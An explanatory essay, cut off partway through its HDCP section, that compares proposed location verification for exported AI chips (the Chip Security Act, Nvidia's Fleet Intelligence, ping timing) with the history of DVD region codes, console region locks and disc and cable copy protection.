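# Region codes, copy protection and console hacks as precedents for tracking AI chips

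## What chip location enforcement asks of a chip

Chip location verification means checking which country an advanced AI chip is in after it has been sold. AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators that companies use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia, an American firm, is the dominant supplier. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China, and in December 2026 Congress came close to requiring that every such chip sold abroad come with a way to show where it has gone.

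For forty years, film studios, console makers and phone carriers have sold devices tied to a place or to the seller's permission, and customers have found ways around these restrictions. That history is the closest thing chip tracking has to a track record, but it applies only where the chip rules work the way the older locks did.

### How chips go missing, and how many

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a forbidden user or country. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs lawfully, someone relabels them and ships them on to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may hold a handful of chips or 10,000.

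Two features of the trade make smuggling easier, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so American officers have little chance to stop a shipment. The chips then often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and they can be diverted at any of those sales. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of enforcement, relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips and occasional overseas visits. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up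 after the initial export.

Tavenner cites the latest estimate, that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which she equates to one or two leading AI supercomputers. This figure is uncertain, since indictments and journalists' investigations have exposed a little over ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. To estimate the total, researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security build statistical models that rely on a guess at the share of smuggling that remains undetected. The total is twice the known amount if half is undetected and ten times if 90% is, so the same evidence supports totals that differ by a factor of five.

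The investigations also mix different kinds of evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the nonprofit C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, and linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to one Singapore company, Megaspeed. Those purchases alone do not show that chips were diverted. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 1 December 2026, under oath before a House panel, he accepted that some chips had reached China, as Representative Gregory Meeks recounts in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

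Location checks would not flag chips sold to China under license, because the government allowed them to go there. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosure reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. That is about twice the smuggling estimate.

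### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* page, Cotton's bill gave exporters 180 days to add location verification to covered chips and required them to report any diverted chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* tracker. The rewrite extended the deadline to a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, suspects that the chip industry secured this change.

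In early December 2026 Eastland reported for Bloomberg that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the bill, along with two other chip bills, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. She wrote that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last sign-off needed. Her sources said that the bills had changed little and that the final text would appear within days. As of 4 December Congress had not passed the package, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

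*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed for the House defence bill at the end of June, is the most detailed version close to that date. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that enables reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it. The rule would cover data-centre AI chips and the computers that contain them, but not gaming cards, ordinary processors or anything inside the United States.

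The amendment would accept several kinds of evidence. One is a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site. Another is a periodic statement from an American company, its subsidiary or another entity Commerce trusts that all the chips are accounted for; an American company must also show that it keeps continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The amendment also accepts ping-based location verification, which times a chip's reply to a trusted server, and any other method that gives "significant confidence". Commerce would choose among these and could set different requirements for different regions and buyers. Of the methods the amendment names, only the ping needs anything from the chip itself.

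Some of these options work better than others. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest buyer could hide violations before the auditors arrive. Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed whether five families of methods were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software fell short on security, as did geolocation by satellite or by network layout. The team then simulated more than 10 million cost scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, though that result depends on the inputs the team chose to vary.

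The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a mechanism that stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or any other feature that may hinder the chip's functioning. Nor does it direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. Under the Act, a chip found in Shenzhen would therefore keep working, but the final rule may require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. Commerce would also have to study stronger mechanisms within two years and estimate what it would cost an opponent to defeat them at scale.

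### Fleet Intelligence

While Congress negotiated, Nvidia built a tool that does part of the job. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026, is monitoring software for data centres. The customer installs an open-source agent, a small background program, on its servers. The agent reads data about the GPUs without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia cannot use the software to switch a chip off.

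The software was voluntary at launch. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling because operators with something to hide could decline to use it. In 2026, Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would also require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. The software would verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia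 said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

Nvidia gave no start date, did not explain how the audits would establish location, and has disclosed no penalties for refusing, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes. The mandate applies to companies that run data centres under their own names. It is hard to see how a condition on neoclouds would bind the shell distributor in Grunewald's account, which runs no data centres. Still, the announcement seems at odds with the position of the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member. In March 2026 the association described the Act's requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, though never in writing, that they could meet such requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately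 Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

### Measuring distance with a clock

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, and it does not require the chip to work out its own position. A satellite receiver does work out its own position and then reports it, and the report can be false. Satellite signals are also too weak to get through data-centre walls.

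1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge that contains a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the key on record for that chip.
4. From the elapsed time the server works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

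The random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The last step is short arithmetic. The round-trip time consists of the journey out, the journey back, and whatever the network and the chip spend on routing, queuing and computing the signature. That last part cannot be less than zero, so dropping it can only make the distance look larger than it is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

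Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. Suppose a buyer has declared that a chip is in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 200 × 4 / 2 = 400 kilometres away, so it is not in China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Some links are faster than fibre, so a cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres a millisecond. That raises the limit to 600 kilometres, which still rules out China.

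A quick reply rules out China, but a slow one is inconclusive and calls for another check. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of the landmark, a range that includes both Johor and Guangzhou. The chip may have moved, or the network may be slow. Delay inside the chip also widens the range, so a chip that takes 10 milliseconds to sign its reply adds 1,000 kilometres to the radius. Landmarks therefore have to be fairly close to the data centres they check, and the chips have to reply promptly.

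The cost of verifying location looks modest compared with the value of the chips, though published estimates differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an IAPS paper, estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer quotes another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented cloud servers, which may explain some of the difference.

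### What the signature rests on

The timing shows that something holding the right key is nearby. Whether it is the chip itself depends on how well the chip protects its key, which is an ordinary device security problem.

In remote attestation, a chip sends a distant server a signed statement about its identity and state. The maker puts a private key into each chip at the factory and keeps a record of the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. The statement can also describe the software the chip is running, but this description is useful only if the software is trustworthy. Makers therefore use code signing, which means the device runs only programs that carry the maker's valid cryptographic signature. Each program checks the next before handing over control. This chain usually starts in the boot ROM, the first program a chip runs, which the factory fixes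 permanently in the silicon. No earlier program exists to check the boot ROM, so it is part of the device's root of trust, the portion whose correctness every later check depends on.

An attacker cannot rewrite the boot ROM, but the maker cannot repair it either, so any mistake in it remains in every unit already sold. Security engineers call the discovery of such a mistake a class break, because one finding defeats a whole model of device. Extracting a single chip's key does less damage, and the maker or the server can respond by revoking the key, which means no longer trusting it. Revocation works well when each device has its own key and has to connect to a server, but badly when thousands of devices share a key or when a device can operate without outside authorization.

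### Stopping a use and revealing it

A preventive control stops a forbidden use, as a locked door does, while a detective control only reveals it, as a camera above the door does. People defeat the two in different ways. Most restrictions that companies have built into consumer devices are preventive, such as a player that won't play a disc from another region or a console that won't run a copied game. The Chip Security Act as drafted, and Fleet Intelligence as Nvidia describes it, are detective.

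A preventive control inside a device has to withstand the device's owner, who can take as long as he likes to open it, measure it and disrupt its power supply, and can buy another if he ruins it. The hardware that does the permitted work can also do the forbidden work, so the only barrier is a decision the device makes about itself, and the owner needs only to change the result. The designer had to close every route years earlier, while the owner needs only one and can use tools that did not exist when the design left the factory. He can also refuse updates by keeping the device off the network. If what he finds is a class break, other owners can repeat it without his skill.

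A detective control puts the decision on a landmark server that the chip's owner cannot reach. The server times the chip's reply and judges it, and its operator can change the rules overnight without modifying any chips. The owner of a diverted chip can stop it from replying, but a missing reply is a clue if someone keeps a register of the chips that should be answering, which is why the IAPS paper recommends pairing delay measurements with a central registry. To fake a reply, the owner needs the chip's key. The chip must therefore still protect a secret in hostile hands, but only in one small part, which an opponent with a state's laboratories may be able to reach.

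The detective approach has no direct effect on the chip. Feldgoise expects it to generate leads for BIS and to raise the cost of smuggling by some unknowable amount, but a lead is only as useful as the investigation that follows. The approach also doesn't reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents computing time on GPUs in Malaysia moves no hardware, and the Commerce Department had to write a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

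Foster wants to go further, with a preventive control. According to Infobae, he plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. A server might issue the licences, but the mechanism that stops an unlicensed chip from running would have to be inside the chip, which the smuggler owns. The disc players and consoles of the past forty years also enforced their restrictions inside hardware that the user owned.

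## Region codes on discs and game consoles

A region code is a marker on a disc or game that a player checks against its own region before playing it. Film studios brought region codes to the DVD in 1997, years after console makers began separating their markets. Like an export control, a region code is meant to make goods sold in one country useless in another. But the studios and console makers were protecting their own income, so they could drop the lock once it was no longer profitable. Customers broke some of these locks, but sellers abandoned others that nobody had broken, so only the broken ones are much evidence of how well a technical restriction holds.

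### Why sellers divided the world

In the 1990s a Hollywood film often reached foreign cinemas months after it opened in the United States, so the American disc could be in the shops while the film was still showing in Sydney. Studios also sold the rights to a film country by country, often to different distributors, and an imported disc took a sale from the company that had paid for the local rights. Another reason for region codes was that a seller earns more by charging each country what its buyers will pay, but only if the cheaper copies stay in the countries where they were sold. Lawyers call genuine goods "parallel imports" when someone buys them abroad and brings them in without the local rights holder's consent.

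Televisions in North America and Japan used a different picture standard from those in Australia and most of Europe, which unintentionally kept videotape markets separate. In a warning to shoppers, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) noted that these standards had made parallel imports of videos impractical. The DVD region code had no such technical basis, and the ACCC called it "an artificial barrier that limits competition from imported DVDs".

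Console makers had the same motives, and they also had to arrange translations and age ratings for each market. Nintendo relied partly on the shape of its cartridges. A Japanese Super Famicom cartridge would not fit the slot of an American Super Nintendo, though the two consoles were essentially the same machine. Disc-based consoles read a region marker instead. Sony held the PlayStation 2 back from mainland China because of piracy, and when it released the console there at the end of 2003, it created a separate region for that market.

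### How a DVD player checks a disc

The DVD system, called Regional Playback Control (RPC), has eight regions.

| Code | Main territories |
|---|---|
| 1 | United States, Canada |
| 2 | Europe, Japan, the Middle East, South Africa |
| 3 | South-East Asia, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong |
| 4 | Australia, New Zealand, Latin America |
| 5 | Russia, parts of eastern Europe, India, most of Africa |
| 6 | Mainland China |
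| 7 | Reserved |
| 8 | Aircraft, cruise ships and similar venues |

A DVD carries one byte of region data, in which each region's bit is 0 if players from that region may play the disc and 1 if they may not. A disc for regions 1 and 4 carries 11110110, with region 1 as the rightmost bit, and a disc with eight zeros plays in any region. The player's firmware, the built-in software that runs it, stores the player's own region number. The player checks the disc's bit for that region and either plays the film or shows an error message.

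The region-code system is not secret, and manufacturers included the check because a contract required it, since nothing in the code could make them do so. Studios encrypted the films on most commercial discs, and a manufacturer that wanted the decryption keys needed a licence from the DVD Copy Control Association, an industry body in California. The association made RPC a condition of the licence.

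Region codes were harder to enforce on computers. Early DVD drives, known as RPC-1, read any disc and left the region check to the playback program, so owners could choose one that skipped it. From 2000 the licence required RPC-2 drives, which store the region number in their own firmware and withhold the keys to discs from other regions. The owner can change the region five times, after which the last choice is permanent. Some owners used up their changes without knowing there was a limit. Computerworld's *ACCC steps up DVD investigation* describes one of them, Chris Thomas, whose Gateway laptop drive locked when he played a Region 1 disc. The ACCC met him and took up his complaint.

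Firmware was a better place for the region check than a playback program, but many drives accepted new firmware without checking for the manufacturer's signature, so hobbyists could publish versions that turned an RPC-2 drive into an RPC-1 drive. Programs that broke the disc encryption also ignored the region code, so their users did not need modified firmware.

### Players sold with the lock off

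Living-room players took less skill to unlock. A manufacturer typically built one model for many countries and set the region late in production, often through a service menu opened by a sequence of buttons on the remote control. Shop staff learned the sequences, and websites listed them by model. Each sequence was a class break, meaning it worked on every player of that model, and entering it took about a minute. Some manufacturers shipped players that ignored the region code, and shops in Britain, Australia and New Zealand advertised "multi-region" as a selling point.

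Manufacturers had little reason to prevent this. They had to include the check to get their licence, but any income it protected went to the studios, and a player that handled every disc was easier to sell. Demand for such players was strongest outside the United States. According to the ACCC, American discs offered Australians a wider choice of titles and more extra features. Americans had less use for foreign discs because their local shops already had the largest catalogue.

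Around 2000 the studios tried to block region-free players by adding a small program to several American releases. The program read the player's region setting and stopped the disc if the player was set to accept all regions. Manufacturers responded with players that let the owner choose a single region for each disc, or that switched regions automatically, and these passed the check. The studios could not change the discs or the players already in people's homes.

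Region coding may still have partly worked. The ACCC thought many Australian buyers did not know about the restriction, and people who never tried to play an imported disc had no reason to look for a multi-region player. Nobody seems to have counted the discs that moved between regions, so we can only guess how much of the price difference survived.

The Australian and New Zealand authorities largely took the customers' side. Australian law at the time stopped shops from importing films for resale but let consumers buy them overseas for personal use, so region codes obstructed purchases that the law allowed. The ACCC investigated whether region codes made Australians pay more for DVDs. In March 2001 its chairman, Allan Fels, said that a deal among manufacturers to use the codes "looks like an anti-competitive agreement", according to an *Australian IT* article quoted in Linux Today (2001).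 The ACCC also warned in a submission to Parliament that a broad reading of the rules on PlayStation copy protection could allow copyright owners to act against resellers of modified DVD players.

In 2006, the Australian Parliament addressed that worry by making it illegal to break certain technical protections, except those that stop a lawful foreign copy of a film or game from playing in Australia. New Zealand wrote a similar exclusion into its copyright law in 2008. It had already protected cinemas with a 2003 law that barred commercial imports of a film for nine months after its first release, so New Zealand law supported staggered releases but not region codes.

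### Studios and console makers lose interest

Blu-ray, the high-definition disc that followed the DVD in 2006, cut the number of regions to three: roughly, the Americas with Japan and South-East Asia; Europe with Africa and Australasia; and the rest of Asia with Russia. A program on the disc reads the player's region and allows or blocks playback. By leaving computer drives out of this check, the designers gave up the stronger arrangement that RPC-2 introduced. Several studios released most of their discs without region restrictions. Ultra HD Blu-ray, which arrived in 2016, has no region codes.

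Multi-region players had made the codes less useful, but the studios' business had also changed. By the 2010s studios were releasing big films around the world within a few days, partly to get ahead of pirated copies. This removed the main reason to hold back a disc. Streaming services could also set terms for each country from their own servers.

Console makers dropped region codes unevenly. Sony's PlayStation 3, launched in 2006, played games from any region, though it kept the codes on films and older PlayStation games. By then, high-definition televisions had removed most of the old difference in picture standards. Publishers could still lock a PlayStation 3 game, but hardly any did. Nintendo's earlier handhelds had mostly played games from anywhere, but the company region-locked the 3DS in 2011. It dropped the lock on the Switch in 2017, except in mainland China, where cartridges released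 by its partner Tencent run only on consoles that Tencent distributed.

Part of the restriction had moved from the machine to the customer's account. Sony's PlayStation Vita, a handheld of the same period, ran cartridges from any country, but the games a customer could download depended on the region of their account. Sony's servers decided what each account could buy, so the Vita's hardware did not have to enforce this restriction.

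Microsoft dropped the Xbox One's region lock before the console went on sale. In early June 2013 it published rules for the console, which was due that November. Discs would work only in countries where the console was officially supported, publishers could limit the resale of games, and the console would have to contact Microsoft's servers at least once every 24 hours. On 10 June Sony announced that the rival PlayStation 4 would play used discs and would not need to connect to the internet regularly. On 19 June, after many complaints, Microsoft withdrew these rules.

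Microsoft's daily check resembles the operating licence that Representative Foster wants for AI chips. Microsoft dropped the check because its customers could buy a PlayStation instead, so the episode is evidence about competition between sellers, not about whether such a check can be defeated. A law would bind every American chip designer, so a buyer could not escape it by choosing another American brand.

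### Steam keys and the European Commission

Steam, Valve's online shop for PC games, had an effective region lock, over which the European Commission fined Valve and five publishers. Publishers sold some of their games as activation keys, codes that unlock a game on Steam, and distributors charged less for these keys in some countries than in others. Steam gave publishers a territory control function that could limit where a key would activate, according to PC Gamer's *EU Commission fines Valve and five PC publishers €7.8 million*. Between 2010 and 2015, certain keys would not activate outside eight countries: Czechia, Poland, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, according to the Commission's findings in Windows Central's *European Commission fines Valve and 5 game publishers €7.8 million*. Valve's systems decided whether a key would activate, so a buyer in Germany with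 a cheap Polish key had nothing on his own computer to modify, although he could try to disguise his location.

In January 2021 the European Commission fined Valve and five publishers, Bandai Namco, Capcom, Focus Home, Koch Media and ZeniMax, a total of €7.8 million for geo-blocking. The case covered about 100 games, according to bit-tech's *European Commission fines Valve and five other companies for geo blocking*. Focus Home paid the most, €2.9 million, and Bandai Namco the least, €340,000. The publishers received reductions of 10 or 15 percent for cooperating. Valve, which did not cooperate, was fined €1.6 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

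The Commission objected that the arrangement cut off passive sales, in which a distributor fills an order it did not solicit. A Polish distributor could not usefully fill an order from France, because the key would not work there. Valve had removed most of the restrictions in 2015, before the Commission opened its case, but it disputed the findings and went to court.

The EU's General Court dismissed Valve's action on 27 September 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-172/21* (2023), the blocking was meant to eliminate parallel imports and so protect high royalties for the publishers and margins for Valve, not to protect the publishers' copyright. The court held that copyright entitles an owner to payment for a licence but does not guarantee the highest possible payment or justify artificial price differences between national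 markets.

Under that reasoning, some region locks remain legal. Mondaq's *Valve Corporation v Commission* explains that the court accepted that a publisher may adopt geo-blocking on its own to protect its copyright, or grant a licence for a limited territory, but may not agree with other companies to use such measures against parallel imports. In 2001, Fels made much the same complaint about an alleged agreement among manufacturers of DVD players and discs. Legal action ended the practice in the Valve case, which customers had not managed to do by technical means.

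### The Japan-only Switch 2

Region locks had mostly faded over two decades when Nintendo introduced a new kind in June 2025, selling two versions of its Switch 2 console in Japan. The ordinary multi-language version cost 69,980 yen and was available only from Nintendo's own online store. A Japanese-language version cost 49,980 yen, or about $334, and was the only one in general shops, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo will sell a cheaper $330 Switch 2 in Japan*. In the United States the console cost $449.99 before sales tax. The Japanese price included a 10 percent tax, so the pre-tax gap was larger than the $116 difference between the listed prices.

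The weak yen created the problem. It averaged 152 to the dollar in the year to March 2025, compared with 145 the year before, according to Nintendo's *Financial Results Explanatory Material* (2025). A price that Japanese families would accept was therefore low for foreign buyers, and 76 percent of the company's sales that year came from outside Japan. Consoles bought in Japan and resold abroad could undercut foreign sales more than three times as large as those in Japan. The weak yen also made each console sold in Japan less profitable, because Nintendo buys most hardware components in dollars. Its president, Shuntaro Furukawa, told investors in February 2026 that better-than-expected Japanese sales would lower profit, according to Nintendo's *Nine Months Financial Results Briefing for Fiscal Year Ending March 2026* (2026).

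The lock covers only language and account. The cheaper console displays its menus only in Japanese, whereas earlier Switch consoles offered a choice of languages, and it accepts only Nintendo accounts whose country is set to Japan. According to Notebookcheck, cartridges from other countries should still run, and the console works abroad with a Japanese account, although its owner can buy downloads only from the Japanese store. The restriction also allows some export trade. Play-Asia, an online shop that sells to importers, lists a limited-edition Japan-only model with a warning about the account and the language.

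### What a region lock has to achieve

A customer will import a product when the saving is greater than the trouble, which a simple inequality expresses:

local price − foreign price > shipping + import tax + value lost to the lock

At launch, the Japanese Switch 2 was about $116 cheaper than the American model. Shipping and tax used up part of that saving, and the inconvenience of the lock had to outweigh the rest. It easily did for someone who could not read Japanese and already owned games on an American account. A Japanese speaker in California would have found the lock almost no inconvenience, but Nintendo could tolerate losing that sale. Resellers need many ordinary customers, so a restriction that most foreign buyers dislike can spoil their business even if it never stops a determined individual.

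Price changes alter the incentive to import a console. In May 2026 Nintendo raised the price of the Japan-only console to 59,980 yen, citing the cost of memory chips, and left the multi-language model at 69,980 yen. It also set a new American price of $500 from September. At the exchange rate in BGR's *It Might Be Cheaper To Buy A Nintendo Switch 2 In Japan*, the multi-language model costs about $429 in Japan, roughly $70 less than the new American price, though at launch it cost more than the American console. It has no language or account lock. Nintendo's control over who can buy from its Japanese store holds back exports of that model, but that control ends once a buyer has the console.

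Nintendo also avoided the weakness that undid the DVD code, which was that the studios wanted the lock but the manufacturers had to build it. Nintendo designs the console, runs the account system and keeps the extra income, so no partner profits from leaving the lock off. Chip tracking is closer to the DVD arrangement, because the American government wants the location check but Nvidia would have to supply it, and Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or moves on to China. However, careless DVD manufacturers risked a licence dispute, whereas a chip company that neglected its duties under the Chip Security Act would be breaking the law.

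## Copy protection on discs and video cables

DVD player manufacturers accepted the region check because the licence for the decryption keys they needed required it. The keys were also a weak point. A film has to play without a connection to the seller, so every player must contain a key that unlocks it, and the player's owner can take the player apart to look for that key. A chip that signs location pings also has to keep its key from its owner.

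Film studios and electronics companies have put such secrets into millions of devices under three schemes: CSS on DVDs, AACS on Blu-ray discs and HDCP on video cables. People extracted secrets from all three, and the schemes differ mainly in how the licensor could respond.

### CSS and DeCSS

The industry introduced the Content Scramble System (CSS) around 1996. A studio encrypted a film with a title key and encrypted the title key with a disc key. It then put about 400 copies of the disc key on the disc, each encrypted with a different player key. The DVD Copy Control Association gave each licensed manufacturer at least one player key to build into its products, so any licensed player could unlock a copy of the disc key, then the title key, then the film. But this meant a single leaked player key could open every DVD. The studios could leave the copy of the disc key encrypted with that player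 key off new discs, but then every player that used it would stop playing new releases.

The first leak came from a dispute over Linux, the free operating system. According to *Cryptography in Home Entertainment*, the association licensed playback programs for other systems but refused to license Linux developers, whose code anyone can read. In October 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian working with anonymous collaborators, released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The group had found a player key in a commercial Windows program from Xing Technology, which had not hidden the key properly.

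Withdrawing Xing's key would not have protected CSS, because the cipher was weak too. Its 40-bit key had only 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. The short key is usually attributed to American export rules, which then restricted stronger encryption, though Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, could not see why the National Security Agency would care about films. An attacker could also avoid trying every value, because the cipher loads 16 bits of the key into one small register and 24 bits into another, runs both, and adds their outputs. Anyone who knows a few bytes of the result can guess the 16-bit part, subtract its output, and work out what the other register must have contained.

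On 30 October 1999, Stevenson's *More on CSS* (1999) reported an attack that recovered the key from six known bytes in about 2^16 (65,536) steps, some 17 million times fewer than trying every key. Nine days later, Stevenson's *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (1999) concluded that CSS would not protect films even if manufacturers stored their keys securely in hardware, because an attacker no longer needed those keys. The studios could not change the cipher without making existing players useless.

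### AACS and the revocation of players

HD DVD and Blu-ray discs arrived in 2006 with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), designed by a group that included Disney, Sony, Intel and Microsoft. AACS replaced DVD's home-made cipher with AES, a public standard, and used 128-bit keys. Its designers also expected keys to leak from some players, so they gave the licensor a way to revoke one player without disabling others of the same model.

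The simplest way to do this would be to give every player its own key and put a separate encrypted copy of the disc's "media key" on the disc for each player that has not been revoked. For 2^31 (about two billion) players, at 16 bytes a copy, that would take 34 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc can store.

AACS uses a tree of keys instead, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explained in December 2007 at CCC, a hacker conference in Berlin. Every player is a leaf on the tree. The licensor sorts the players into groups, each made up of one branch minus a smaller branch inside it, and every possible group has its own "processing key". Each disc's header, the media key block, contains the media key encrypted once for each group the licensor wants to admit. A player in one of those groups can work out the processing key, use it to get the media key,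 and then decrypt the film. A revoked player is in none of those groups, so it can't do this.

Suppose there are eight players. To revoke player 3, the licensor needs a single group: players 1 to 8, except 3. To revoke players 3 and 6 it needs two groups, players 1 to 4 except 3 and players 5 to 8 except 6. The size of the header therefore depends on how many players the licensor has revoked, not on how many it has sold. Revoking *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 entries, and about 1.25*r* on average. In a tree of *N* players, each one stores this number of keys:

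½ (log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1

Each player stores 7 keys in a tree of eight players and 497 in a tree of two billion. The EFF was not sure that the licensor used exactly this method, or that the tree was that large.

The licensor also has to find out which player leaked its keys. If an attacker runs an online service that decrypts discs, the licensor can send it specially made headers that only half of the suspected players could decrypt, and halve the list of suspects each time. *AACS*, a series of blog posts from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes this method. About 31 probes would pick out one player in two billion, provided the attacker used only one player's keys and returned honest results. Studios can also put several slightly different versions of a scene on the disc, with each player able to decrypt only one. Each of these scenes in a pirated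 copy cuts the list of suspects to about an eighth, according to Freedom to Tinker, the blog that carried the series, so eleven scenes would be enough to identify the player.

Attackers got their first keys from PCs, because a playback program needs its keys in memory while it runs and the computer's owner can read that memory. In December 2006 a programmer called muslix64 published BackupHDDVD, which decrypted an HD DVD if the user supplied the right title key, and hobbyists began to collect title keys online. In February 2007 they found a processing key that decrypted every AACS disc released up to then. In April the licensor revoked the keys of two playback programs, PowerDVD and WinDVD, and their users had to install updates before they could play new films.

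Attackers broke a new key block on 17 May 2007, five days before the first discs using it went on sale. Later versions lasted from no time at all to about six months before being broken.

| Key block version | First discs | Reported broken |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 |
| 9 | about 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 |
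| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 |

The 2009 dates are when hobbyists announced their results, and commercial attackers may have been quicker. SlySoft, a company in Antigua, sold a program that decrypted discs as they played. The EFF told its CCC audience that SlySoft was breaking key blocks faster than the licensor could update them.

Revoking an AACS player did not protect discs already sold, because players never contacted the licensor and learned of revocations only from the headers of new discs. In January 2007 Princeton CITP described an attacker who keeps a player's keys secret and releases title keys for a few films a week. If the licensor revokes the player, the attacker has no more reason for secrecy and can publish the player's keys, which open every older disc. The licensor may therefore do better to tolerate the slow releases, and an attacker who understands this will release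 title keys just slowly enough to avoid revocation.

Princeton CITP then modelled the contest as a race. Let *C* be the average time attackers need to break a new player, and *L* the time over which a new disc earns most of what protection adds to its sales. If both sides play well, the studios keep roughly this share of the value of protection:

C / (C + L)

The post guessed that *C* would be weeks and *L* months. If *C* is three weeks and *L* is three months, the studios keep about a fifth. If attackers took six months, as the slowest reports in the table suggest, the studios would keep two-thirds. The formula ignores the trouble and legal risk of using unlicensed tools, so it probably understates what the studios kept. By the formula, CSS was worth nothing after 1999, yet studios kept using it. Revocation restored some control for a while over new releases, the discs that mattered most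 to the studios.

### HDCP and its master key

The player decrypts the disc and then has to send the picture to the screen. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), developed by Intel and licensed by its subsidiary Digital Content Protection, encrypts the picture again for transmission over the cable. Any player has to work with any television, so two devices that have never been connected must agree on a key by themselves.

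In the first version, each device has a public vector, a list of 40 zeros and ones with exactly 20 ones, and a secret vector of forty 56-bit numbers. When someone connects two devices, they exchange public vectors. Each then takes the 20 of its own secret numbers that line up with the ones in the other's public vector and adds them up, ignoring any digits beyond 56 bits. Both arrive at the same total, which becomes their shared key. This works because the licensor calculated every secret vector from the same secret matrix, a symmetric 40 × 40 table of numbers:

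secret vector = matrix × public vector

A 2 × 2 matrix is enough to show how this works and why it fails. Suppose its top row is 2 and 5 and its bottom row is 5 and 3. Real public vectors contain only zeros and ones, but using other small numbers makes the example shorter.

| Device | Public vector | Secret vector |
|---|---|---|
| Player | (1, 2) | (2×1 + 5×2, 5×1 + 3×2) = (12, 11) |
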